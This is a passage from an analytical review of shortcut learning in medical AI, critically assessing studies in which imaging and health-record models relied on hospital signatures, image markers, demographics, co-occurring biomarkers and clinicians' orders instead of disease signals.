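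In Indiana the network's AUROC was 0.815, which is lower than 0.931 but no worse than its results within Mount Sinai or within the NIH. All the Indiana patients came from one system, so differences between systems could no longer raise the AUROC. The 0.931 overestimated how well the network could separate sick from healthy patients at any single hospital.

Zech and colleagues tested for reliance directly by assembling five cohorts, each with 10,000 Mount Sinai patients and 10,000 NIH patients. They kept the share of patients with pneumonia at 5% in every cohort but varied how the cases were divided between the two systems, then trained a network on each cohort.

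| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC, both systems | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks did better on familiar hospitals as the gap in prevalence grew, which is good evidence that they relied on which hospital a film came from. The evidence that this made them worse elsewhere is weaker. All four unbalanced networks did worse in Indiana than the balanced one, but Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest Indiana result and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced network. Every comparison also uses the same 39 films, so the four lower results are not independent.

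Reliance on a machine need not cause any drop at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to associate portable scanners with pneumonia and generalise well, since many hospitals X-ray their sickest patients that way. It would still be of limited use to a doctor who ordered the portable scan because the patient was so ill. (Chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, raise a similar problem for models that detect the condition.)

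### COVID-19 films from separate collections

Early in the pandemic, several teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the collections then predicts the label perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this design to find out what such networks learn.

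The first dataset, the NIH set, combined 112,120 negative films from the NIH with 408 positive films from an online repository, many of them copied from figures in scientific publications. The Valencia set was meant to be cleaner. Its 96,270 negative films came from one hospital in Valencia, Spain, and its 1,596 positive films came from several hospitals in the same region but from a different period.

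In the version of the work published in 2021, networks trained on the NIH set had an AUROC of 0.992 on new films from that set and 0.76 on the Valencia set. Networks trained on the Valencia set had an AUROC of 0.995 on their own set and 0.70 on the NIH set. The NIH-trained networks therefore lost about half of their performance above the 0.5 of random guessing. The networks clearly failed at new sites, and drawing both groups from one region did not prevent this.

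A drop in AUROC can have several causes. The Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, so some positive patients may have had no visible sign of disease on their films. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted as positive only the films on which a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19, and the drop in AUROC remained. Simpler models generalised no better, so excessive model complexity is an unlikely explanation.

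Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a prediction, often highlighted the lungs but also the image edges and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. To check this, the researchers edited the films, first swapping the side markers between one positive and one negative film. The negative film's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, raising the predicted probability from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive film's log odds fell by 5.63, although the network still called it positive. Both changes were much larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. In another negative film, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive films, multiplied the predicted odds by about 700. In the published version, the researchers repeated both edits on a random sample of films and found the same effects.

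The edits are the best evidence of reliance in this work, because they changed the marker without changing the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues also conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. They argue that some of the performance that remained on the new dataset may also come from shortcuts, such as patient positioning, that hold in both datasets. This is plausible, but part of their argument is that networks can easily learn to recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. That shows the information was available, but how much it contributed to performance remains uncertain.

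The relationship between beam direction and label can also reverse between datasets. In the NIH set, the front-to-back view made up 40% of the films from the negative source and 26% of those from the positive source. In the Valencia set, it made up about 5% of the negative films and 58% of the positive ones. A network that learned from the NIH set to treat this view as a sign of health would be wrong about most of the positive films in Valencia.

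DeGrave and colleagues cropped each film to its central 75%, which removed the text markers, and retrained the networks, but the results on outside films did not improve. They suspect that the networks relied instead on other differences between the sources. Taking both positive and negative films from the same Valencian hospitals over the same period helped more, raising the AUROC on the NIH set from 0.70 to 0.80 with about a twentieth as many images.

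Later work supports the view that the problem lies in how a dataset is assembled. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks designed to detect one type of difference at a time. Sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative films in COVIDx, an open dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. These results don't show whether any diagnostic network relied on those differences, and a dataset that passes both checks can still contain other shortcuts.

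### Hip fractures after matching

A signal confined to one part of an X-ray, such as a marker, can be edited out. It is much harder to edit out a scanner's effect on every pixel, or the fact that a doctor ordered the X-ray as urgent. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) instead changed which patients they tested the model on.

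One study used 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture. Models based on the image could identify the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00, the manufacturer with 0.98, urgent orders with 0.79 and fractures with 0.78. A model that used only hospital process variables, such as the scanner, the department and the order's priority, predicted fractures better, with an AUROC of 0.89. Adding the image to those variables did not improve the prediction.

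For the reliance test, the researchers paired each of 207 fracture films with a film without a fracture. In a matched test set, the two groups have similar values for the matched variables, so a model can no longer gain by recognising them. The more variables the researchers matched, the worse the model did:

- With randomly chosen controls, the AUROC was 0.77.
- Matching on age and sex left it almost unchanged, at 0.76.
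- Matching also on body mass index, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67.
- Matching on hospital process variables as well lowered it to 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58.

A model that could detect fractures should still have separated fractured from intact hips in the last test, so this model's failure to do so is strong evidence that it relied on the matched variables as a group. The test doesn't isolate the contribution of any one variable. All the films came from the same health system, so the result isn't evidence that the model would fail at a new site.

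The model's design probably made this outcome more likely. Badgeley and colleagues took a network trained on everyday photographs, reduced its description of each film to ten numbers and fitted a logistic regression to them. The ten numbers captured the main ways the films varied, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. A thin fracture line may hardly have affected them. The network also received films shrunk to 299 × 299 pixels.

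Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a hip fracture network that Gale and colleagues had built in Australia, and its AUROC was 0.99 both before and after matching. That network first located the hip joint and then examined it at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. It was trained on about twice as many films, and fractures were four times as common among them. The Australian data had fewer variables to match on, so the test was less demanding. Even so, a model that keeps an AUROC of 0.99 after matching is unlikely to depend heavily on the matched variables.

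Relying on these signals can also do harm when the model stays in the same hospital. A radiologist may treat the model's score as new evidence and add it to what the patient's history suggests, although the score partly reflects that history. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with a formula that treats the image score and the patient's details as independent. The formula reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. The loss is small, and the formula only roughly approximates a radiologist's reasoning.

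### Skin markings and refried beans

Doctors sometimes outline a suspicious mole in surgical ink before they remove it, so ink can become a sign of the doctor's suspicion. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues reported that such markings affected a network that distinguished melanomas from benign moles. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that rated several benign moles as more suspicious when there were markings next to them, which significantly reduced its specificity. Ink on the surrounding skin does not change the mole, so this is evidence that the network relied on the markings. The resulting false alarms can occur in the clinic where the network was developed.

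Whether ink acts as a shortcut depends on the task. The researchers behind the close-up images kept photographs with surgical markings in their dataset, which they used to separate invasive melanomas from those confined to the top layer of skin. Every lesion in it required removal, so ink could not separate benign moles from cancers. They acknowledge a theoretical risk that doctors had outlined the more suspicious-looking melanomas more often, which could still have made the ink useful for predicting invasion.

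Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a critique of the language people use about AI, describes the network's accuracy as moderate and argues that the task should have been impossible if the model had any real understanding. That seems too strong, because diet varies with region, age and sex, and a knee X-ray may contain traces of the clinic and of the patient's age and sex. The network could have used any of these to predict diet without detecting an effect of beans on the knee.

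The result shows only that knee films contain information associated with diet. If a network can predict something as remote as diet from a knee film, above-chance accuracy is poor evidence that the target visibly affects the tissue.

### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

Producing an image of a tissue slide takes more steps than taking an X-ray. A laboratory freezes the tissue or fixes it in formalin, cuts it, stains it with haematoxylin and eosin, and scans it. Laboratories differ in their stain recipes, staining times, scanners and image compression. The Cancer Genome Atlas, the public collection used in Bensmail's gene comparison, contains slides from many hospitals. Researchers have used it to train networks to predict mutations and survival from a tumour's appearance.

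*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) examined slides from over 3,000 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas with six types of cancer. Networks could identify the hospital that had submitted a slide with an average AUROC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. Differences between the hospitals' patients explain little of this result, since a network given only clinical characteristics averaged 0.623. Standardising the colours of the slides lowered the average AUROC, but it stayed above 0.85 for every cancer and every standardisation method.

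Howard and colleagues tested whether other predictions depended on the hospital's signal by comparing two forms of cross-validation, a method that divides patients into parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the others. In the standard form, patients from one hospital end up in both the training and the test data. The "preserved-site" form keeps all patients from a hospital in the same part, so the network is always tested on hospitals that were not in its training data.

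Across 58 clinical, genetic and demographic features, AUROC was on average 0.069 lower under preserved-site cross-validation, which keeps hospitals apart, than under standard cross-validation. The networks could predict 56 of the features under standard cross-validation, but 20 of these were no longer detectable under the preserved-site method. For example, AUROC for RHOA mutations in head and neck cancer fell from 0.733 to 0.470. AUROC fell much less for features with a clear basis in the tissue. It changed little or not at all for tumour grade, oestrogen receptor status and several mutations, including TP53 in breast cancer.

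This is evidence of failure at new hospitals. The signature is a likely cause because most of the features that failed had no obvious visible basis, but there are other possible causes. Howard and colleagues note that some mutations were rare enough for chance to affect the results, and that keeping hospitals apart can remove a real biological association if it exists at only one of them. In the colorectal data, a few hospitals supplied most of the patients, so some of the parts were badly unbalanced.

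One check tested more directly whether networks relied on the look of a hospital's slides to predict ancestry. Most of the patients at the University of Chicago had African ancestry, unlike those at the other hospitals that supplied breast cancer slides. Networks trained on other Chicago slides wrongly assigned African ancestry to European patients there more often than networks that had never seen the hospital, as would be expected if they relied on the slides' look. But the check covered only 20 patients, three of them of European ancestry.

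A network's internal features can encode which hospital a slide came from even if the network was never trained on slides. *Biased data, biased AI* (2023) used the features of two networks with the same architecture to identify the hospital for 8,579 slides from more than 140 hospitals. Accuracy was 70% with a network trained only on non-medical images and over 86% with one trained to classify cancers in the same collection. The cancer-trained network thus encoded the hospital more strongly, though this may simply be because a network adapted to tissue records more of everything on a slide.

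### Pathology foundation models

Since these studies, many developers have moved to foundation models, large networks trained on huge numbers of slides, usually without diagnostic labels. A foundation model turns each small patch of a slide into a representation called an embedding, and developers then train a simple classifier on the embeddings. Training on so much varied data might make the models insensitive to which hospital a slide came from.

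de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch $i$ they found the $k = 50$ patches with the most similar embeddings and computed a "robustness index":

$$R_k = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}(y_j = y_i)}{\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}(c_j = c_i)}$$

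The numerator counts neighbours with the same cancer type $y$, and the denominator counts neighbours from the same centre $c$. If an average patch had 30 neighbours with its cancer type and 40 from its centre, the index would be 0.75. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, less than the older Phikon's 0.84. A simple classifier could identify the centre from Phikon-v2's embeddings with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 83% for the cancer type.

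De Jong and colleagues also examined mistaken diagnoses, to look for reliance on the centre as well as encoding of it. They used a classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, and looked at the neighbours responsible for each error. To keep the comparison fair, they included only breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied slides. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of the misleading neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. The centre therefore affected the classifier's answers, which is evidence of reliance, although the classifier already had patches from every centre in the test.

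Each centre in this comparison had supplied equal numbers of breast and colon slides, so the centre gave no information about which cancer a patch contained and was not a shortcut. The errors arose because patches from the same laboratory were so alike that this similarity outweighed the difference between the cancers. Balancing the data removes the predictive value of the centre, but here it did not prevent these errors.

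Robustness scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) used 25 neighbours instead of 50 and added a measure of how tightly slides cluster by centre. PathoROB is a larger benchmark, with 28 biological classes from 34 centres. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) used it to evaluate ten foundation models after further training. These scores measure how embeddings are arranged, so a better score does not guarantee better diagnoses at an unfamiliar hospital.

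*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues evaluated 20 foundation models and found none fully robust, with robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692), so scale seems to help. Accuracy dropped across medical centres even after the researchers standardised the stains and corrected the embeddings for differences between centres. The remaining drop could come partly from centre signatures that the corrections missed and partly from real differences between the centres' patients.

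## Patient demographics and co-occurring disease as stand-ins

Few doctors would want a diagnosis to depend on a scanner's mark on a film, because the mark comes from the hospital's equipment. It is harder to judge whether a model should use age, sex, race and other illnesses, because these are characteristics of the patient and some of them help cause the disease the model is supposed to detect.

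Years of high blood pressure enlarge the heart, so an enlarged heart becomes more common with age at any hospital. But age also affects who reaches a hospital and when. In the United States nearly everyone over 65 has public health insurance, while some younger people are uninsured and may put off seeing a doctor until they are very ill. The younger patients in an American dataset may therefore be sicker than those in a dataset from a country that insures everyone. In Bellamy and colleagues' causal account, the path from age to disease through blood pressure holds in both countries, but the path through insurance does not. A network that can estimate age from an X-ray learns the two effects combined, and data from one hospital are not enough to tell how much of the association will hold elsewhere.

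### Recognising race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists widely assume they cannot do themselves. The chest X-rays came from about 209,000 patients in three collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta. For Black patients, the AUROC was 0.94 to 0.99 on new X-rays from the same collection and 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from the other two. Networks also recognised race in chest CT scans (AUROC 0.96, and 0.87 and 0.90 on scans from two other sources) and in mammograms (0.81).

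Gichoya and colleagues could not identify any feature of the image that explained how the networks recognised race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and the disease labels reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. The networks' AUROC was still about 0.95 after the brightest pixels were masked to remove information about bone density. Networks could also recognise race in films so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. In most cases, they performed almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole.

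One of their checks supports this conclusion less well. When they trained a network on Boston films with the same distribution of disease in each group, the AUROC was 0.75. Disease may therefore contribute more than the other checks suggest, or the balanced data may have contained too few films. The finding also doesn't extend to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, and that these predictions remained accurate at other institutions. The networks' predictions of race were less accurate, did not generalise well and seemed to depend on characteristics already known to differ between racial groups.

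A network trained to recognise race is different from a diagnostic network that uses race. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the X-ray work, came closer to testing for such use with the new-layer test that Glocker and colleagues criticised. The features of a network trained to detect disease identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.86, which is evidence that the network encoded race but not that it relied on it. Gichoya and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models appear to use race to produce different outcomes for different groups. They base this on disparities reported in earlier publications and acknowledge that they established no new ones.

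### Demographic encoding and missed disease

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 disease models on MIMIC-CXR, one for every combination of four tasks, four demographic attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. Three of the tasks were detecting fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung and an enlarged heart. The fourth was predicting "No Finding", the label for a film with none of the abnormalities listed in the dataset. The attributes were age, sex, race, and sex and race combined.

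The researchers measured how often a model wrongly cleared patients who were ill. This is the false-negative rate for the three diseases and the false-positive rate for "No Finding", where a positive prediction means that the patient looks healthy. The "fairness gap" is the difference in this rate between two groups, such as patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100, or Black and White patients.

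Models trained in the ordinary way had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups, and the size varied a lot by specialty. An earlier version of the work, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), reported a gap of 43 points between age groups for retinal disease, but gaps below 2 points for skin images.

The researchers measured encoding with the same new-layer test. Models that encoded the demographic attribute more strongly tended to have larger fairness gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for age in the "No Finding" task, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung.

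Yang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the models use demographic shortcuts. The correlations are consistent with that but don't establish it, since a change in training settings could increase both the demographic encoding and the gap in error rates without one causing the other. A direct test would have to change only the encoding. Even when a model uses age appropriately, error rates can differ between age groups because the disease is more common in one of them.

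The training methods included five alternatives to ordinary training:

- ReSample equalises how often each group appears in training.
- GroupDRO gives more weight to whichever group the model currently does worst on.
- DANN trains a second network to guess the patient's group from the representation, and trains the disease model to make that guess fail.
- CDANN does the same while taking the disease label into account.
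- MA averages the model's weights over the course of training and does not use the groups at all.

The group-based methods worked well on new films from Boston. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of 20 points between the youngest and oldest groups, and some GroupDRO and DANN models closed it with a similar AUROC. Yang and colleagues call a model "locally optimal" if no other model with at least the same performance has a smaller gap on data from its training site.

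### Fair in Boston, unfair elsewhere

The researchers then tested the Boston models on five other collections, which differed greatly in how much disease they contained.

| Collection | Location | Images | "No Finding" | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 39.8% | 3.4% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 10.0% | 8.7% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 53.8% | 4.7% |
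| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | – | 28.4% |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 34.9% | 0.3% |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 41.2% | 0.7% |

Models with a higher overall AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher one elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between models' fairness gaps in Boston and on outside films. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid and age, but it was positive and below 0.5 in three combinations and negative in five others, where models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

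A simple decomposition shows how a fair model can become unfair. If $G$ is the difference in error rate between groups 1 and 2, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes in each group's error rate after the move, then

$$G_{\text{new}} = G_{\text{home}} + (\Delta_1 - \Delta_2)$$

Training on home data can shrink $G_{\text{home}}$, but it doesn't directly control the other two terms. One "No Finding" model, trained at Stanford, had a gap of only 0.1 points between women and men there. In Boston, the share of ill patients it wrongly cleared rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points. The formula doesn't explain why the move affected women more. Part of the change may come from the decision threshold, which the researchers set separately for each dataset.

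Developers rarely have data from the hospitals that will later use their model, so Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a model using only data from the development site. They first discarded models whose AUROC was too far below that of the best ordinary model. They compared each rule's choice with the fairest model available at the new site, across 42 combinations of external dataset, task and demographic attribute. On average, fairness gaps at new sites were smaller when they chose the model whose features predicted the demographic attribute least accurately than when they chose the model with the smallest gap at the development site. DANN, which removes demographic information from the representation, did best of the six training methods.

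A plausible explanation is that a model must encode age to rely on it, so weak encoding limits the harm done if the link between age and disease changes. A small gap on the Boston data offers less protection, because it may depend on a balance of errors particular to those patients.

The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of about $10^{-93}$ suggests. The researchers' rank-sum test cannot give a value below about $10^{-15}$ when it compares two sets of 42 results, so they probably applied it to their 1,000 random resamples of those results. A p-value calculated that way depends largely on the number of resamples. Only eight of the 42 combinations involve race, and all eight come from Stanford, because its collection was the only outside one that recorded race.

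### BRAF mutations and microsatellite instability

Like age, a second abnormality can stand in for the target. Many developers train networks to predict a tumour's mutations from an ordinary stained slide, which would be cheaper than sequencing its DNA. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review of work up to March 2026, includes 110 studies of such predictions in cancers of the digestive system and liver alone.

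Muhammad Dawood and colleagues examined such models in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, published in Nature Biomedical Engineering in 2026. They analysed 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026). A biomarker here is a molecular property of the tumour, such as a mutation, that can guide treatment. Some biomarkers occur together more often than by chance, and others rarely occur in the same tumour. A network trained to detect one biomarker can therefore score well by recognising tissue changes associated with another.

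Dawood and colleagues tested for this by comparing patients who had the same value of a related feature. If a model predicts a mutation partly from tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cancer looks, it can't use grade to distinguish patients whose tumours all have the same grade. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that accuracy fell substantially within groups such as high-grade breast cancers, but gives no figures. The Pathologist describes similar declines when the researchers grouped patients by the total number of mutations in the tumour.

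A model's performance can fall within groups even if it did not use a shortcut. If a mutation makes tumours more aggressive, high grade is one of its effects, and comparing only high-grade tumours removes part of the real signal. Limiting the comparison this way may also leave the cases that are hardest to tell apart, whatever features the model uses.

Dawood and colleagues also compared the networks with predictions from tumour grade alone. For certain tasks, the University of Warwick reports accuracy of just over 80% for the networks and around 75% for grade. Pathologists already assess grade, so at most about five points of accuracy would be new in those tasks. The similar accuracies don't prove that the networks were using grade, since the two methods could be right about different patients. Combining them and measuring the improvement over grade alone would show how much the image adds.

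BRAF, a gene involved in cell growth, gives the clearest example. In bowel cancer, BRAF mutations often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA that occurs when the cell's repair system fails. MSI tends to change the look of the tissue, for instance by attracting immune cells. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 bowel tumours have MSI, and that BRAF is mutated in 75 of these and in 50 of the 850 stable tumours. A model that detects MSI perfectly but knows nothing about BRAF flags 75 of the 125 mutated tumours and 75 of the 875 others. Its AUROC for BRAF is

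$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{75}{125} - \tfrac{75}{875}\right) \approx 0.76$$

Within either group, MSI or stable, every tumour gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. The model misses all 50 stable tumours with the mutation. It would do much worse at a clinic for Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition whose tumours usually have MSI but rarely a BRAF mutation. If only 15 of the 150 MSI tumours there had the mutation, and the stable tumours were as before, the AUROC would fall to 0.54.

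These mistakes would affect treatment, because immunotherapy often works against tumours with MSI, while drugs that block the BRAF protein are meant for tumours with the mutation. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* quotes Dawood and colleagues' warning that a model that does not distinguish the two can have a high AUROC and still not be clinically useful.

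In *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 731 patients to predict many biomarkers at once and tested it on 645 patients from two other cohorts. The AUROC was 0.93 for MSI and 0.78 for BRAF. BRAF scores tended to follow MSI scores, so they were misleading for stable tumours with the mutation and for MSI tumours without it. Tumours with and without the mutation were harder to separate within the MSI or stable group than across all patients. Still, the 39 stable tumours with a BRAF mutation had slightly higher BRAF scores than stable tumours without one, so the network may have learned something about BRAF itself.

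Gustav and colleagues also trained a version without MSI as a target. Its AUROC for BRAF fell only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.76 in one test cohort and from 0.83 to 0.82 in the other. The slides still contained the tissue pattern, and some of the remaining targets were closely associated with MSI.

The network's overall performance held up in cohorts outside its training data. External validation can expose a model that relies on a hospital's scanner, but it is less likely to expose one that relies on MSI, because MSI and BRAF mutations occur together at most hospitals. The problem shows only in patients whose tumors have one without the other, and they are a minority even in the Lynch example (185 of 1,000, compared with 125 of 1,000 in the first example).

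### Whether a model should use these features

The main argument for excluding a demographic feature is that its link with disease may not last. The main argument for including it is that groups can differ in actual risk, and a model that ignores the difference will give some groups the wrong probability.

Both arguments can be right about the same model. Suppose that a hospital has 1,000 younger patients, 10% of them with a certain disease, and 1,000 older patients, 40% of them with it. At any age, a sign on the film appears in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. One model uses the sign and the patient's age, and another uses the sign alone. They give these probabilities:

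| Patient | Model with age | Model without age |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, sign present | 31% | 57% |
| Younger, sign absent | 3% | 8% |
| Older, sign present | 73% | 57% |
| Older, sign absent | 14% | 8% |

At this hospital, the model with age is calibrated for both groups and has a higher AUROC than the model without age (0.86 against 0.80). If doctors investigate everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, those using the model without age will not investigate 560 older patients who lack the sign, 80 of whom are ill. Yet the model without age has no fairness gap, because it misses 20% of sick patients in each group. The model with age misses 20% of sick younger patients and no sick older patients.

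Yang and colleagues found the same conflict in their own models. For "No Finding", models with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration error between groups (correlation −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race). The fairer models also had lower average precision and F1 scores, which both combine the share of cases a model detects with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

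Now move both models to a hospital where 25% of each age group has the disease. The model without age is correctly calibrated there. The model with age gives older patients with the sign a risk of 73% and younger ones 31%, although the true figure for both is 57%. It also flags 650 older patients without the sign, whose risk is only 8%. Both models have an AUROC of 0.80 at the new hospital, so that measure gives no warning. (I chose a hospital with the same overall prevalence, and otherwise the model without age would need recalibrating too.)

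Yang and colleagues accept that some demographic features belong in a model. Sex directly affects the risk of breast cancer, for example, and they would match the model's reliance on such a feature to the size of its causal effect. Race may affect disease indirectly, such as through socioeconomic status, and that relationship can vary between places and periods. They leave the choice to whoever deploys the model.

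*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) defends encoding more strongly, concluding that removing demographic information from a representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Some encoding may help if the model learns the physical differences relevant to the task instead of social categories such as race. This is compatible with the finding that weak encoding transferred better, because that finding was an average over particular datasets and provides little evidence about a disease that differs between groups.

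Excluding a feature is also harder in an imaging model than in a tabular one, where developers can delete a column. Gichoya and colleagues doubt that developers can make imaging models "colourblind", since race remained recognisable after every reasonable change to the films. DANN changes the model's representation instead of the film, so it may reduce the information about race even where filtering fails.

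Better calibration is a weaker argument for including demographics in a model when the labels are less accurate for some groups. Suppose that two groups have the same rate of disease, but doctors diagnose only half of the cases in one of them because its members get fewer tests. A model that uses group membership can learn to predict half the true risk for that group, and it will still look calibrated against the recorded diagnoses.

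To settle a given case, developers would first need labels from a test that every patient received. They could then check whether the difference in risk between, for example, older and younger patients with the same findings stays the same across several hospitals and years. If it does, including age is probably right. If it varies, developers should test models with and without age at hospitals outside the development data, comparing calibration within each group and decisions at the threshold doctors would use. I think race needs stronger evidence than age because more of its association with disease comes from circumstances that vary between places, and some of those circumstances can be measured directly.

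The useful test of the BRAF model compares patients with the same MSI status. If the slide doesn't improve the prediction of BRAF status within either the MSI or the stable tumours, a hospital that routinely tests for MSI would learn nothing new from the model, however high its overall AUROC.

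## Clinicians' decisions recorded in health records

An X-ray shows part of the patient's body, but a health record consists mostly of things that staff decided to measure, prescribe or write down. A creatinine result describes the patient's kidneys, but a second creatinine test at 3 a.m. also shows that a nurse or doctor was worried. A model can use both kinds of information, and how much it relies on signs of staff concern can depend on the random seed, as it did in D'Amour and colleagues' kidney-injury models.

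### From suspicion to a sepsis label

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals run models that recalculate every patient's risk several times an hour. To test such a model, researchers need to know when each case began, and many use a consensus definition called Sepsis-3. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition using two criteria. Doctors must have suspected an infection, meaning they ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics at around the same time. The patient's score on a scale of organ failure must also have risen by at least two points between 48 hours before the suspicion and 24 hours after it.

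Suppose that a 70-year-old woman is recovering from surgery. Her record for one day might contain these entries:

| Time | Entry | What a model can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Routine observations, all normal | Her physical state |
| 12:00 | Routine observations, pulse and temperature slightly raised | Her physical state |
| 14:00 | Observations every half hour from now on | A nurse is worried |
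| 14:30 | Orders for lactate and blood cultures | A doctor suspects sepsis |
| 15:00 | Lactate result, high | Her physical state, from a test that suspicion prompted |
| 15:15 | Order for antibiotics | A doctor has decided to treat |
| 17:00 | Worse kidney and platelet results | Her physical state, and the time of the sepsis label |

A model that raises an alarm at 15:30 is 90 minutes earlier than the label but an hour later than the doctor. Deleting the orders from the model's inputs would not solve this, because the inputs would still include the half-hourly observations and the lactate result, which exists only because someone suspected sepsis.

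The label also depends on the doctor's judgement. If nobody had ordered cultures and antibiotics, this woman would count as a patient without sepsis, however ill she became. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out sepsis that doctors never treated. The label may come late, too. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition.

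The lactate order is already in the record at 15:30, so using it then is not data leakage in the usual sense. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that this model would therefore pass a leakage check. The check establishes that the order came before the prediction, but not that it would exist before anyone suspected sepsis.

### Asthma, test orders and hospital charges

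Care can also distort a prediction when the model's inputs don't record it. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a 1990s project that trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One rule-learning model associated a history of asthma with a lower risk of death. The association was real because doctors usually sent patients with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If hospitals had used the model's predictions to send these patients home, the patients would have lost the intensive care that lowered their risk.

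The project's most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the asthma pattern too and might have learned others that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues proposed a model that adds up a separate, visible contribution from each feature and some pairs of features. This model also associated asthma with lower risk, but a doctor could see this and correct it.

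Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied how well the ordering of laboratory tests predicts three-year survival, apart from the results. They used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and examined 272 common tests. For 233 of the tests, the presence of an order was associated with survival, whatever the result. They could compare timing with results for 174 tests, and timing predicted survival better for 118 of them. A test in the middle of the night, or soon after the previous one, usually means that a clinician is worried about the patient.

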